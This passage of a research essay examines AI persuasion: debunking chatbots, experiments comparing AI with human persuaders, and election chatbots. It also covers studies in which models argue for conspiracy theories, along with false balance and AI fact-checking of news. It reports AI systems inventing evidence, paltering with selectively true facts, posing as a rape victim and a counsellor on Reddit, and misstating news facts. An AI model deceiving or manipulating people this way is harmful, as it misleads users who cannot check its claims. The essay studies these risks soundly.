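The user who thinks a vaccine causes a disease may not believe in any conspiracy, so evidence from conspiracy theorists applies to her only in part. The nearest results in the 2024 study come from people with theories about the COVID-19 pandemic, whose confidence in those theories fell by 11.8 points. Undark also mentions a study in which ChatGPT answered myths about Alzheimer's disease accurately enough to satisfy physicians, and a Brazilian chatbot that people used on WhatsApp to check rumours about COVID-19. These examples suggest that a chatbot can give good answers about health and that some people will ask for them, but neither shows how much anyone's beliefs improved.

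The Trump and Kirk experiments also don't show that a chatbot would do better than an ordinary vaccine leaflet. Their fact sheets listed what reporters knew about a shooting a week earlier. A health service can take years to write a leaflet that addresses parents' most common worries, which gives the leaflet some of DebunkBot's advantage in answering people's actual reasons. A health service also wants people to get vaccinated, and someone whose confidence that a vaccine is dangerous falls from 70% to 60% may still refuse it.

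### How large is the epistemic benefit?

When a belief was plainly false, the conversations made people more accurate, since any drop in confidence in a false claim improves a person's Brier score. The improvement lasted two months, which is rare. Gianluca Demartini, a data scientist who was not involved in the 2024 study, told Undark that the conversations seemed to be the strongest intervention so far against conspiracy theories.

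But most people did not stop believing, as the psychologist Robbie Sutton points out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*. He adds that the needs that led people to their theories are still there. In the Trump and Kirk experiments, believers' ratings across the conspiracy questions averaged about 65 and 63, so after a seven-point fall the average believer still thought a conspiracy was more likely than not.

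It is less clear that everyone in those experiments should have become more confident that nothing was hidden. A week after the attack on Trump, nobody knew the gunman's motive, and officials were still reviewing how he had got onto a roof with a rifle. A sensible person could have thought undisclosed factors were fairly likely. The researchers also included people whose answers were only possibly conspiratorial. These people had rated the chance of a cover-up at 48.5 on average, close to "uncertain", and some of them may have been well calibrated before the AI argued with them. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation had somewhat more effect on people who began with more confidence in their theory, which is encouraging because they probably had the most to correct.

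The studies provide much less evidence about whether people's beliefs became better supported or their reasoning improved. Participants heard relevant evidence that the control groups did not, but the researchers mainly measured confidence. They did not report asking people to evaluate a new argument, for example, or to explain to a friend why the old theory fails. If a person starts to doubt that the Moon landings were fake because a chatbot had an answer to everything, her belief is more accurate, but she may not be able to answer the next believer she meets.

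It is also unclear how many people would have these conversations without being paid. The participants were mostly Americans who take online surveys for money, and Costello and colleagues doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot. Even with payment, 32 people quit during the debunking conversations about Trump, compared with three during the unrelated chats, though in the Kirk experiment similar shares quit both kinds of conversation. In the 2024 article, the team suggests that AI accounts could reply to people who post conspiracy theories on social media. That would reach people who never sought a conversation, but it would also be open to Tsai's objection to pressing arguments on people who didn't ask for them, which hardly applies to volunteers in an experiment.

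The researchers also made the most difficult decision themselves by telling the model which kind of belief to attack and, for recent events, supplying the facts. In ordinary use, an assistant would have to decide which of its users' beliefs are false. If it decides wrongly, or someone instructs it to argue for something false, the same skill at arguing can spread false beliefs. Even in these experiments, the model sometimes got the facts wrong. In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, it told people that Charlie Kirk had not been murdered.

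## Does truth have an advantage when an AI argues?

In the 2024 experiments, DebunkBot argued against conspiracy theories that were nearly all false. Its success shows that an AI can argue people out of false beliefs, but perhaps an AI can argue people into them just as easily. People who want assistants to persuade by giving reasons tend to assume that arguing people into false beliefs is harder, because true claims have more and better evidence behind them and listeners will notice. The experiments gave this assumption only a little support. The chatbot did not significantly lower belief in the true theories that participants named, but there were few of them.

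A better test, called the symmetry test, is to have an AI argue for true claims and for false ones, and compare how far people move. If a method moves people equally toward true and false claims, its success is no evidence of benefit, because it would have succeeded whichever side it took. If a chatbot convinces people of true and false claims equally often, a user can't treat being convinced as evidence that it is right.

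Symmetrical persuasion can even make people less accurate on average. Suppose that someone is 50% confident in a claim, which gives her a Brier score of 0.25. If an AI moves her 13 points towards the truth, her score improves by 0.113, but if it moves her 13 points away, her score worsens by 0.147. Write *d* for the size of the shift and *s* for the share of conversations in which the AI argues for the truth. Her expected score afterwards is

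*s*(0.5 − *d*)² + (1 − *s*)(0.5 + *d*)² = 0.25 + *d*² − *d*(2*s* − 1)

This is better than 0.25 only if *s* is greater than (1 + *d*)/2. An AI that moves people 13 points has to be right more than 56.5% of the time, and one that moves them 25 points has to be right more than 62.5% of the time. An AI that is right 95% of the time is well above both thresholds, so persuasion that fails the symmetry test can still help, but the benefit depends on how well somebody chose the AI's conclusions.

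### What makes an AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political persuasion, run between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 British adults. The experiments used 19 language models, from ones small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and a politically balanced set of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and agreement rose about 9 points more than in a control group that had no such conversation.

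The researchers varied the models and their instructions to see what made the difference:

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | +2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | +0.6 |
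| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | +0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training, the adjustments a developer makes after a model's initial training on text. The researchers also trained a second model to choose between replies by predicting how much each would change the user's view. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o, so a group that can't afford a leading model can still get a persuasive one.

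Tailoring arguments to users' opinions, demographics and politics never made AI more persuasive by more than a point, though many people have feared that AI would persuade this way. The researchers tried eight sets of instructions, and the one about facts and evidence worked best. Models were less persuasive when told to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, than when simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

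Persuasion correlated most strongly with claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims an arguer makes in a conversation. Across the sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, though with a very wide margin of error (0.05 to 0.99). Claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion among all the versions tested, and 75% among the models that companies had post-trained.

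This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that people respond to evidence, as long as the evidence is true.

### More claims, less accuracy

To check, the researchers had GPT-4o extract every fact-checkable claim from the models' messages, 466,769 in total. A version of GPT-4o that could search the web then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate. This threshold is lenient, but using average scores instead gave similar results. Two professional fact-checkers also rated a sample of 198 messages, and their ratings agreed well with the model's (a correlation of 0.84). All of those messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the agreement is weaker evidence that the ratings of other models' messages are reliable.

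By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate. But most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to focus on facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also more persuasive than its predecessor but about 13 percentage points less accurate. Choosing the most persuasive replies from open models reduced accuracy by only about 2 points.

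The conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive had an average effect of 15.9 points. The AI made about 22 claims in each, and 30% were inaccurate. In the average conversation it made between five and six, and 16% were inaccurate. So a user who talked to the most persuasive AI heard roughly seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and about three times as many accurate ones.

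Falsehood doesn't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. More likely, a model that has to keep producing claims makes more mistakes, and listeners don't penalise it for them.

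These experiments can't serve as the symmetry test because the models argued for policies, and a claim like "Britain should raise a tax" isn't simply true or false. But the experiments suggest that training an AI to win arguments is a poor way to make it truthful.

### Debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

Later experiments from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford show how strong the effect of claim density may be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three experiments were about ten British policy stances, and the fourth was about donating to charity. People chatted by text with either a human persuader or an AI such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, without knowing which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

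The human persuaders had a financial incentive to do well. The best persuader in most groups won £1,000, and tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and got about eight hours of paid research time. The tournament winners had placed highest among 1,154 ordinary people who competed to change strangers' minds.

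| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | The AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was not statistically significant.

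The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. With these limits, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the human and AI groups, claim density predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

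Claim density can't be the whole explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54%, so coached debaters must have made only four or five claims, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. Each claim may be more persuasive when a person makes it than when an AI does, although the study's test of this fell just short of significance. The slower AI also gave its listeners more time to think of objections, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer claims from that of a slower conversation.

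Listeners couldn't tell when a persuader was getting things wrong, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that they favour truth. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims made people feel they had learned a lot, just as accurate ones did. These reactions aren't necessarily foolish, because someone who can't check a claim during a conversation has to judge it by how plausible it sounds, and a fluent AI makes its mistakes sound plausible.

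### Candidates in three countries

Policy debates at least put both sides' claims before the public. In an election, one side's AI may be less accurate than the other's. Before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

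According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), the American conversations moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposition supporters by up to ten points. About one in ten participants in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, changed which candidate they said they would vote for. Chatbots that had to argue without facts were far less persuasive. Rand, who also worked on this study, takes this as evidence against the common view that people ignore facts that conflict with their party loyalties.

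Most of the claims the researchers checked were accurate, but AIs that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate ones, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Rand told AFP (in a report carried by Vanguard) that the models probably reproduce a pattern in their training data, since studies have found that right-leaning content on the internet is less accurate on average. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), warn that AI persuasion can therefore spread "uneven inaccuracies". A company that gave every campaign the same chatbot with the same rules might still mislead one side's audience more than the other's.

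That finding doesn't settle whether truth has an advantage, because a candidate can be good or bad whether or not the claims supporting them are accurate. A test of that question needs arguments for conclusions that are themselves true or false.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came closest to running the symmetry test in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, meaning they rated their confidence in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

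The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed in the first experiment and the standard version in the second. In the third, they added an instruction to use only accurate claims. In the fourth, they used newer models from four companies. In every experiment except the third, they allowed the AI to invent evidence, whichever side it argued for.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
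|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o with the accuracy instruction | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

When allowed to lie, GPT-4o was about equally good at both tasks, and neither difference was statistically significant. The newer models moved people further in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. After standard GPT-4o gave one participant some invented evidence, their confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aeroplanes to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99%.

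Judged by their average effects, arguments from these models fail the symmetry test, but the full results are a little better for truth. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. If an AI took each side equally often, about 70% of the people who changed their minds that much would have moved towards the truth. A change that large is therefore some evidence that the AI was right, but the person can't tell whether she is among the 30% who moved away from the truth.

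Users' opinions of the AI don't help much either. In the first two experiments, people thought the AI promoting a conspiracy theory was more collaborative and gave stronger arguments and more new information than the one debunking it. But across all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the AI argued for its assigned side, people rated the debunking AI slightly higher.

Truth did have a clear advantage in what people said they would post publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it, though nobody actually posted anything. After hearing arguments against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Arguments for the theory made far less difference, adding at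 most about 9 points to the share who would post in favour. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. The pattern was just as strong among people whose private beliefs hadn't moved the AI's way, which fits that explanation.

Corrections also worked well. After the conversation, everyone who had heard arguments for a theory read a notice that the AI might have deceived them, then talked to a second chatbot that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this left them about 6 points less confident in the theory than when they started. In the fourth, a similar second conversation didn't undo the change of mind in people who had heard arguments against their theory. Corrections can therefore reverse the effects of deception when someone exposes it, but a real campaign of deception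 would not come with a notice.

### Using only true claims

In the first two experiments, the model was allowed to invent evidence, which limits what they can show about rational persuasion. A fabricated statistic looks like a reason, but the listener can't properly inspect it, and people who want AI to persuade by reasons don't want it to lie. The third experiment is closer to what they have in mind, because the model was instructed to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments.

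With that instruction, the model was more than twice as effective when arguing against conspiracy theories as when arguing for them. The instruction worked partly by making the model refuse, which happened in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory. In those conversations, the model often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

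When the model did try to promote the theory, its effect was still only about 64% of what it had been without the instruction. The fairest comparison leaves out conversations in which the model refused to promote the theory or would have refused if asked. In the remaining conversations, it moved people about 3 points further when arguing against the theory than for it, a difference that was only just significant. The researchers also had not registered this experiment's analyses in advance, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

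Even so, the model persuaded some people of falsehoods using mostly true claims, by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering". Breakey's Anna does something similar, except that she believes her conclusion. In all three GPT-4o experiments, the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate still increased belief.

The experiments suggest that truth's advantage comes mainly from restrictions on the arguer, because listeners are bad at filtering out false claims. The model's character therefore matters a lot. When told to promote a theory in the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 16%, even though it was allowed to lie. Belief in those theories fell by 14 points overall. Claude Opus 4.6 promoted the theories in 97% of its conversations, although under Anthropic's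 constitution, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means. Developers can give truth an advantage, but not all of them do so by default.

### Does this happen outside experiments?

Researchers paid the participants in these studies to read what the AI wrote. Simon points out that elsewhere an AI has to get people's attention first. He cites an estimate that a chatbot can persuade a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 with traditional campaign methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign but would not transform campaigning.

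Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the laboratory results haven't carried over to the real world at all. Much of the evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026:

- Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this, and lost badly. Polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points, whereas effective AI persuasion should have produced a late swing to the Republicans.
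- One campaign sent voters text messages from a chatbot. Only 1.7% replied, and of those, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.
- In OpenAI's first report on covert propaganda operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread.

These facts are evidence against the more alarming predictions, but they are weaker evidence about conversation. People can't argue with an advertisement, even one made with AI. Polls can be wrong for many reasons. Covert accounts mostly post messages to people who aren't paying attention. The text messages are the closest match to the experiments, and they support Simon's point about attention. But an hour is several times longer than the conversations in the experiments, so Tadepalli's figure may undercount the voters who talked for long enough to be affected.

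In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability, including skills such as building relationships and attracting attention, lies somewhere between that of an average person and that of an average professional. The best evidence that AI can change behaviour comes from the last of the UK experiments, in which people could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, more than three times as much as talking to a professional canvasser did. One reason for Linch's doubt is that decisions about fractions of a pound may not tell us much about larger gifts.

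Linch also thinks experiments can underestimate how persuasive AI is. When OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments, the arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile of those from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their views. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum itself, the accounts reached the 98th percentile. But the AI posed as, for example, a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, so the result doesn't show how persuasive an honest AI could be. The forum's users had also asked for arguments, unlike most voters.

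The effects also weaken over time. In September 2026 the UK researchers contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had disappeared, and so had both effects on donations. DebunkBot's effect on conspiracy beliefs had not faded after two months. The effects of arguments about facts may therefore last longer than those of arguments about policy, but nobody followed the DebunkBot participants for as long.

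These doubts apply mainly to people who use AI to reach an unwilling audience. General-purpose assistants already have a willing one, since hundreds of millions of people start conversations with chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. An assistant could also make the same case to the same person many times, which might keep the effect from fading. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions their 2026 experiments leave open.

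## What does a no-persuasion rule cost in news?

People ask assistants about the news and whether something they have just read is true. Those who ask whether it is true want a conclusion, so Tsai's complaint about pressing arguments on people who didn't ask for them hardly applies. A strict no-persuasion rule would still have the assistant set out what each side says without drawing a conclusion. Journalists have long worked in much the same way, and researchers have studied how this affects readers.

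### False balance

False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. In *Balance as bias*, the best-known study of it, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined how four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They concluded that the norm of balanced reporting had pulled public discussion away from what scientists were saying. According to ScienceBlog, government officials overtook scientists as the most cited sources in 1989 and 1990. The coverage suggested that scientists were evenly split when they generally agreed that people were affecting the climate, and a newspaper can give this false impression even if every quotation it prints is accurate.

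The Boykoffs also found that 78% of articles gave balanced coverage of what to do about warming, and counted this as bias too. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that false balance about the science was a real problem, but objects that the Boykoffs failed to separate what the science says from what ought to be done. The objection is a good one, because whether to cut emissions by law or by voluntary agreement depends partly on what people value, and balanced coverage of that choice may be just what readers need. An assistant also has to separate these questions, even when a user asks both in one sentence.

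The Boykoffs studied newspapers. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested how false balance affects people. He showed participants a table showing how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. The experts were film critics in some studies and economists in others. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side, and knew how Koehler had picked the comments.

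People who read the comments thought the experts agreed less, even though everyone had the exact count. They also distinguished less sharply between issues with and without a consensus. On the high-consensus issues, they were less likely to think that experts agreed enough to guide government policy. According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, people who read the comments were about one-third less likely to believe there was a consensus.

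Koehler offers several possible explanations without testing between them. One is that people find it hard to discount a comment even when they know that someone chose it because it disagrees. Another is that two opposing comments suggest an even split, which would pull estimates towards the middle. He measured what people thought the experts believed, not what people believed themselves. But few people can assess a climate model, so a false impression of what experts think will often mislead them about the climate too.

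### Weight-of-evidence reporting

The usual remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting, which states which view the evidence supports and how strongly. Koehler quotes a 2005 description by the communication scholar Sharon Dunwoody, in which reporters still tell the audience that people disagree and describe each view accurately, but also find out which view most experts hold and say so. The BBC's governing body and the American broadcaster NPR have given their journalists similar advice.

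This remedy can still work, even though Koehler found that a complete count of the experts did not cancel out the two comments. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes experiments in which a statement emphasising the expert consensus reduced the weight people gave to climate change deniers. The results are compatible because the Northwestern researchers added a consensus statement to a dissenting view, whereas Koehler added dissenting views to a count. Together, the experiments suggest that stating the consensus helps, and that quoting one expert from each side undoes part of the benefit.

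An assistant can avoid that loss more easily than a reporter, because it doesn't need a spokesman for each side. It can describe the minority's argument, say why most experts reject it, and answer questions about either.

### How assistants answer news questions

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of AI news answers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions ranged from "How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in?" to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

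| Problem | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Any of the problems below | 45% |
| Sources missing, wrong or not supporting the claim | 31% |
| Inaccurate facts or quotations | 20% |
| Too little context | 14% |
| Opinion confused with fact | 6% |
| Opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster* | 6% |

*As a share of the answers that referred to the broadcaster's content.

Some of these mistakes are failures to weigh evidence. Asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot repeated the White House's explanation as fact, though several economists had refuted it. ChatGPT told the Flemish broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those. ChatGPT's answer didn't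 argue for anything, but it was badly misleading. A reader would think that climate change made about one event in nine worse, when the researchers found this in six out of seven of the cases they could study.

The assistants also answered when they should have expressed doubt. They refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, and a BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled gaps with explanation where a good reporter would have said "we don't know". After the earthquake in Myanmar, several assistants mentioned an early American estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths without explaining what it was. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE suggested saying that a forecasting model gave a 35% probability of a death toll in that range. That is better than repeating the range unexplained or leaving it out.

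The journalists sometimes objected to persuasion. They marked Gemini down for telling users that it was "crucial" to limit the rise in temperatures, as if the German broadcaster ARD had said so. Like Inkstain, they distinguished between what is happening to the climate and what people should do about it.

The figures have some limits. The journalists were judging how AI companies treated their employers' work, and the questions told the assistants to use the broadcaster's sources where possible. That instruction may explain some of Gemini's sourcing problems, which affected 72% of its answers and raised the overall average. The models are also more than a year old. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant issue had already fallen from 51% to 37% in six months, and the share that confused opinion with fact had fallen from 12% to 3%. EBU (2025) said it was looking for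 ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

### "@grok is this true?"

On the social network X, people can reply to a post and ask Grok, the network's chatbot, to check it. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025.

The study compared the chatbots with professional fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64% of the time. In an updated version with 188 posts, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). Neither rate is high, but some of the disagreement is probably about intermediate ratings, such as whether a post is half true. It is more worrying that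 on 13.6% of the posts both chatbots rated, one called the claim true and the other called it false.

Renault and colleagues also showed AI fact-checks to Americans in an experiment with 1,592 participants. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests for Grok to check posts, made in January and February 2026. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. Another AI model checked a sample and agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. If these verdicts are roughly right, an assistant that refuses to take sides fails about as many people who doubt something true as people who are tempted to believe something false.

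Other systems do little for people who doubt a true claim. Only 8% of verdicts from 39 professional fact-checking organisations were "true". On X, Community Notes lets volunteers write corrections and rate each other's, but its rules prevent notes that confirm a post from appearing beneath it. Notes are also slower than Grok, which usually answered within about a minute. When a note did appear, it was typically about seven hours after someone first asked Grok.

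But Grok often gives its verdicts without usable evidence. Wack and Warren found that only 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no support. Users can't check support that is vague or missing, so most of Grok's verdicts don't qualify as either rational persuasion or weight-of-evidence reporting.

### A fire and an old video

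Suppose that a warehouse burns down at six in the evening. By eight, a video of men throwing petrol bombs is spreading, with a caption saying that protesters started the fire. In fact the video is three years old and comes from another country. The fire service has said that it doesn't know the cause. A user who has seen the video is 80% confident that protesters were responsible, and asks an assistant whether it's true. It could answer in three ways:

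- **Both sides.** Some people say that protesters started the fire, and others say it was an accident. The cause is disputed.
- **A flat verdict.** No, protesters did not start the fire.
- **A verdict with evidence and uncertainty.** The video does not show this fire, because the same footage appeared in a report on a foreign riot three years ago, which the assistant links to. There is no other evidence so far that protesters were involved. At 7.40 pm the fire service said that it didn't know the cause, so arson is still possible.

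The both-sides answer leaves out the most useful fact, that the video is old. It also presents a rumour as one side of a dispute. The flat verdict is right to reject the video but goes beyond what anyone knows yet.

The Brier score shows when each mistake is worse. As before, *p* is the probability that the evidence supports and *q* is the user's confidence. The avoidable part of her expected score is (*q* − *p*)², and lower is better. This comparison assumes that the both-sides answer moves her to 50%, the flat verdict to 0%, and the last answer to *p*.

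| | If the evidence supports 20% | If the evidence supports 40% |
|---|---|---|
| She gets no answer and stays at 80% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Both sides | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Flat verdict | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Verdict with evidence and uncertainty | 0 | 0 |

The flat verdict beats the both-sides answer only if the claim is less than 25% likely to be true given the evidence. It is nearly as good as the full answer for a claim that investigators disproved years ago, but it can be worse than the both-sides answer two hours after a fire.

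The zeros assume that the assistant judges the evidence correctly and that the user understands how sure it is, and neither is guaranteed. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, found that when a chatbot was unsure about a false headline, people became more likely to believe it. They may have taken its doubt as partial confirmation. So an assistant that is unsure should also say what it is sure of, in this case that the video is old, and what nobody knows yet.

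A strict no-persuasion rule would forbid the last answer, because in it the AI argues that the video is no evidence against the protesters. A milder rule might allow that answer and only forbid the AI from arguing further if the user still blamed the protesters. The milder rule would do much less harm, though perhaps still some, since DebunkBot's longer conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories about recent shootings.

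### The case for holding back

Early verdicts are often wrong. Columbia Journalism Review describes an AI account that wrote Community Notes giving the wrong date for a video of the "No Kings" protests. The account later said it had been wrong and that the video was from 2025. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that Grok struggled when people used it to check claims about the war, amid fake footage of strikes and recycled pictures of older wars. A newspaper can print a correction, but a user who has closed the conversation may never learn that the assistant was wrong.

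A model can't solve this simply by searching the web, either. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims already rated by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. Even models that could reason at length and search the web were unreliable unless the researchers gave them selected evidence. In the first hours of a story, nobody has had time to select that evidence. This is a strong argument against giving unqualified verdicts on breaking news, but a much weaker one for presenting both sides, which can also mislead people when one side is a rumour.

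Audiences may also distrust an assistant that judges political claims, though an experiment by Renault and colleagues suggests that people object to a particular company more than to AI fact-checking in general. Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to fact-checks when they knew that Grok had written them, but not when they knew that Perplexity had. Another experiment, which used invented social media posts, suggests that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with misinformation (LSE USAPP blog, 2025).

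Even a fair assistant could lose one party's trust, though. Renault and colleagues found that both chatbots more often rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier research had found the same pattern among professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people. Softening some of those verdicts to look more even-handed would be false balance. The assistant would do better to show its evidence each time, so that a suspicious user can check more than how often it rules against each party.

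The remaining worry is that a few assistants could come to set the news agenda. Indicator's *Grok is this true* reports a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou in which activity on Community Notes fell below its projected trend in the three months after Grok arrived on X. Something else could have caused the fall, but it may mean that people are letting one company's chatbot replace a system in which volunteers with different politics have to agree. News organisations, whose reporting assistants depend on, may also lose readers. EBU and BBC note that the Financial Times has seen a 25% to 30% drop in readers arriving from search engines.

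Grok has limited control over the news agenda when it fact-checks posts on X, because users choose which posts to ask about. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) also found that Grok's replies often reach only small audiences. An assistant has far more control when someone asks what happened today, because it chooses the stories, and it may not choose the same ones for everybody. When broadcasters asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT's answer to Radio-Canada named Canada and Mexico as the main targets, while Perplexity's answer to VRT in Belgium named the European Union. A no-persuasion rule would not prevent this, because an assistant can leave out a story without arguing for anything.

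## What does a no-persuasion rule cost in education?

Physics students often arrive with the mistaken belief that heavier objects fall faster than lighter ones. Everyday experience seems to support it, since a hammer reaches the floor before a feather. A teacher who never tried to change anyone's mind would have to leave this belief uncorrected.

### Changing an idea the student already has

Psychologists call revising such an idea conceptual change, which is different from learning a fact you had no opinion about. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) describes a classic model of how it happens. The learner first has to become dissatisfied with the old idea. She then needs an alternative that she can understand, finds plausible, and can use to explain what she sees.

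One of Galileo's arguments can produce the dissatisfaction. If heavier stones fell faster, a light stone tied to a heavy one would hold it back, so the pair would fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it would also have to fall faster, which is a contradiction.

The teacher can then offer the alternative. Gravity pulls ten times as hard on a stone with ten times the mass, but that stone also needs ten times the force to speed up at the same rate. If *m* is the mass and *g* is the strength of gravity, the pull is *mg*, and the acceleration is the pull divided by the mass:

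*a* = *mg* / *m* = *g*

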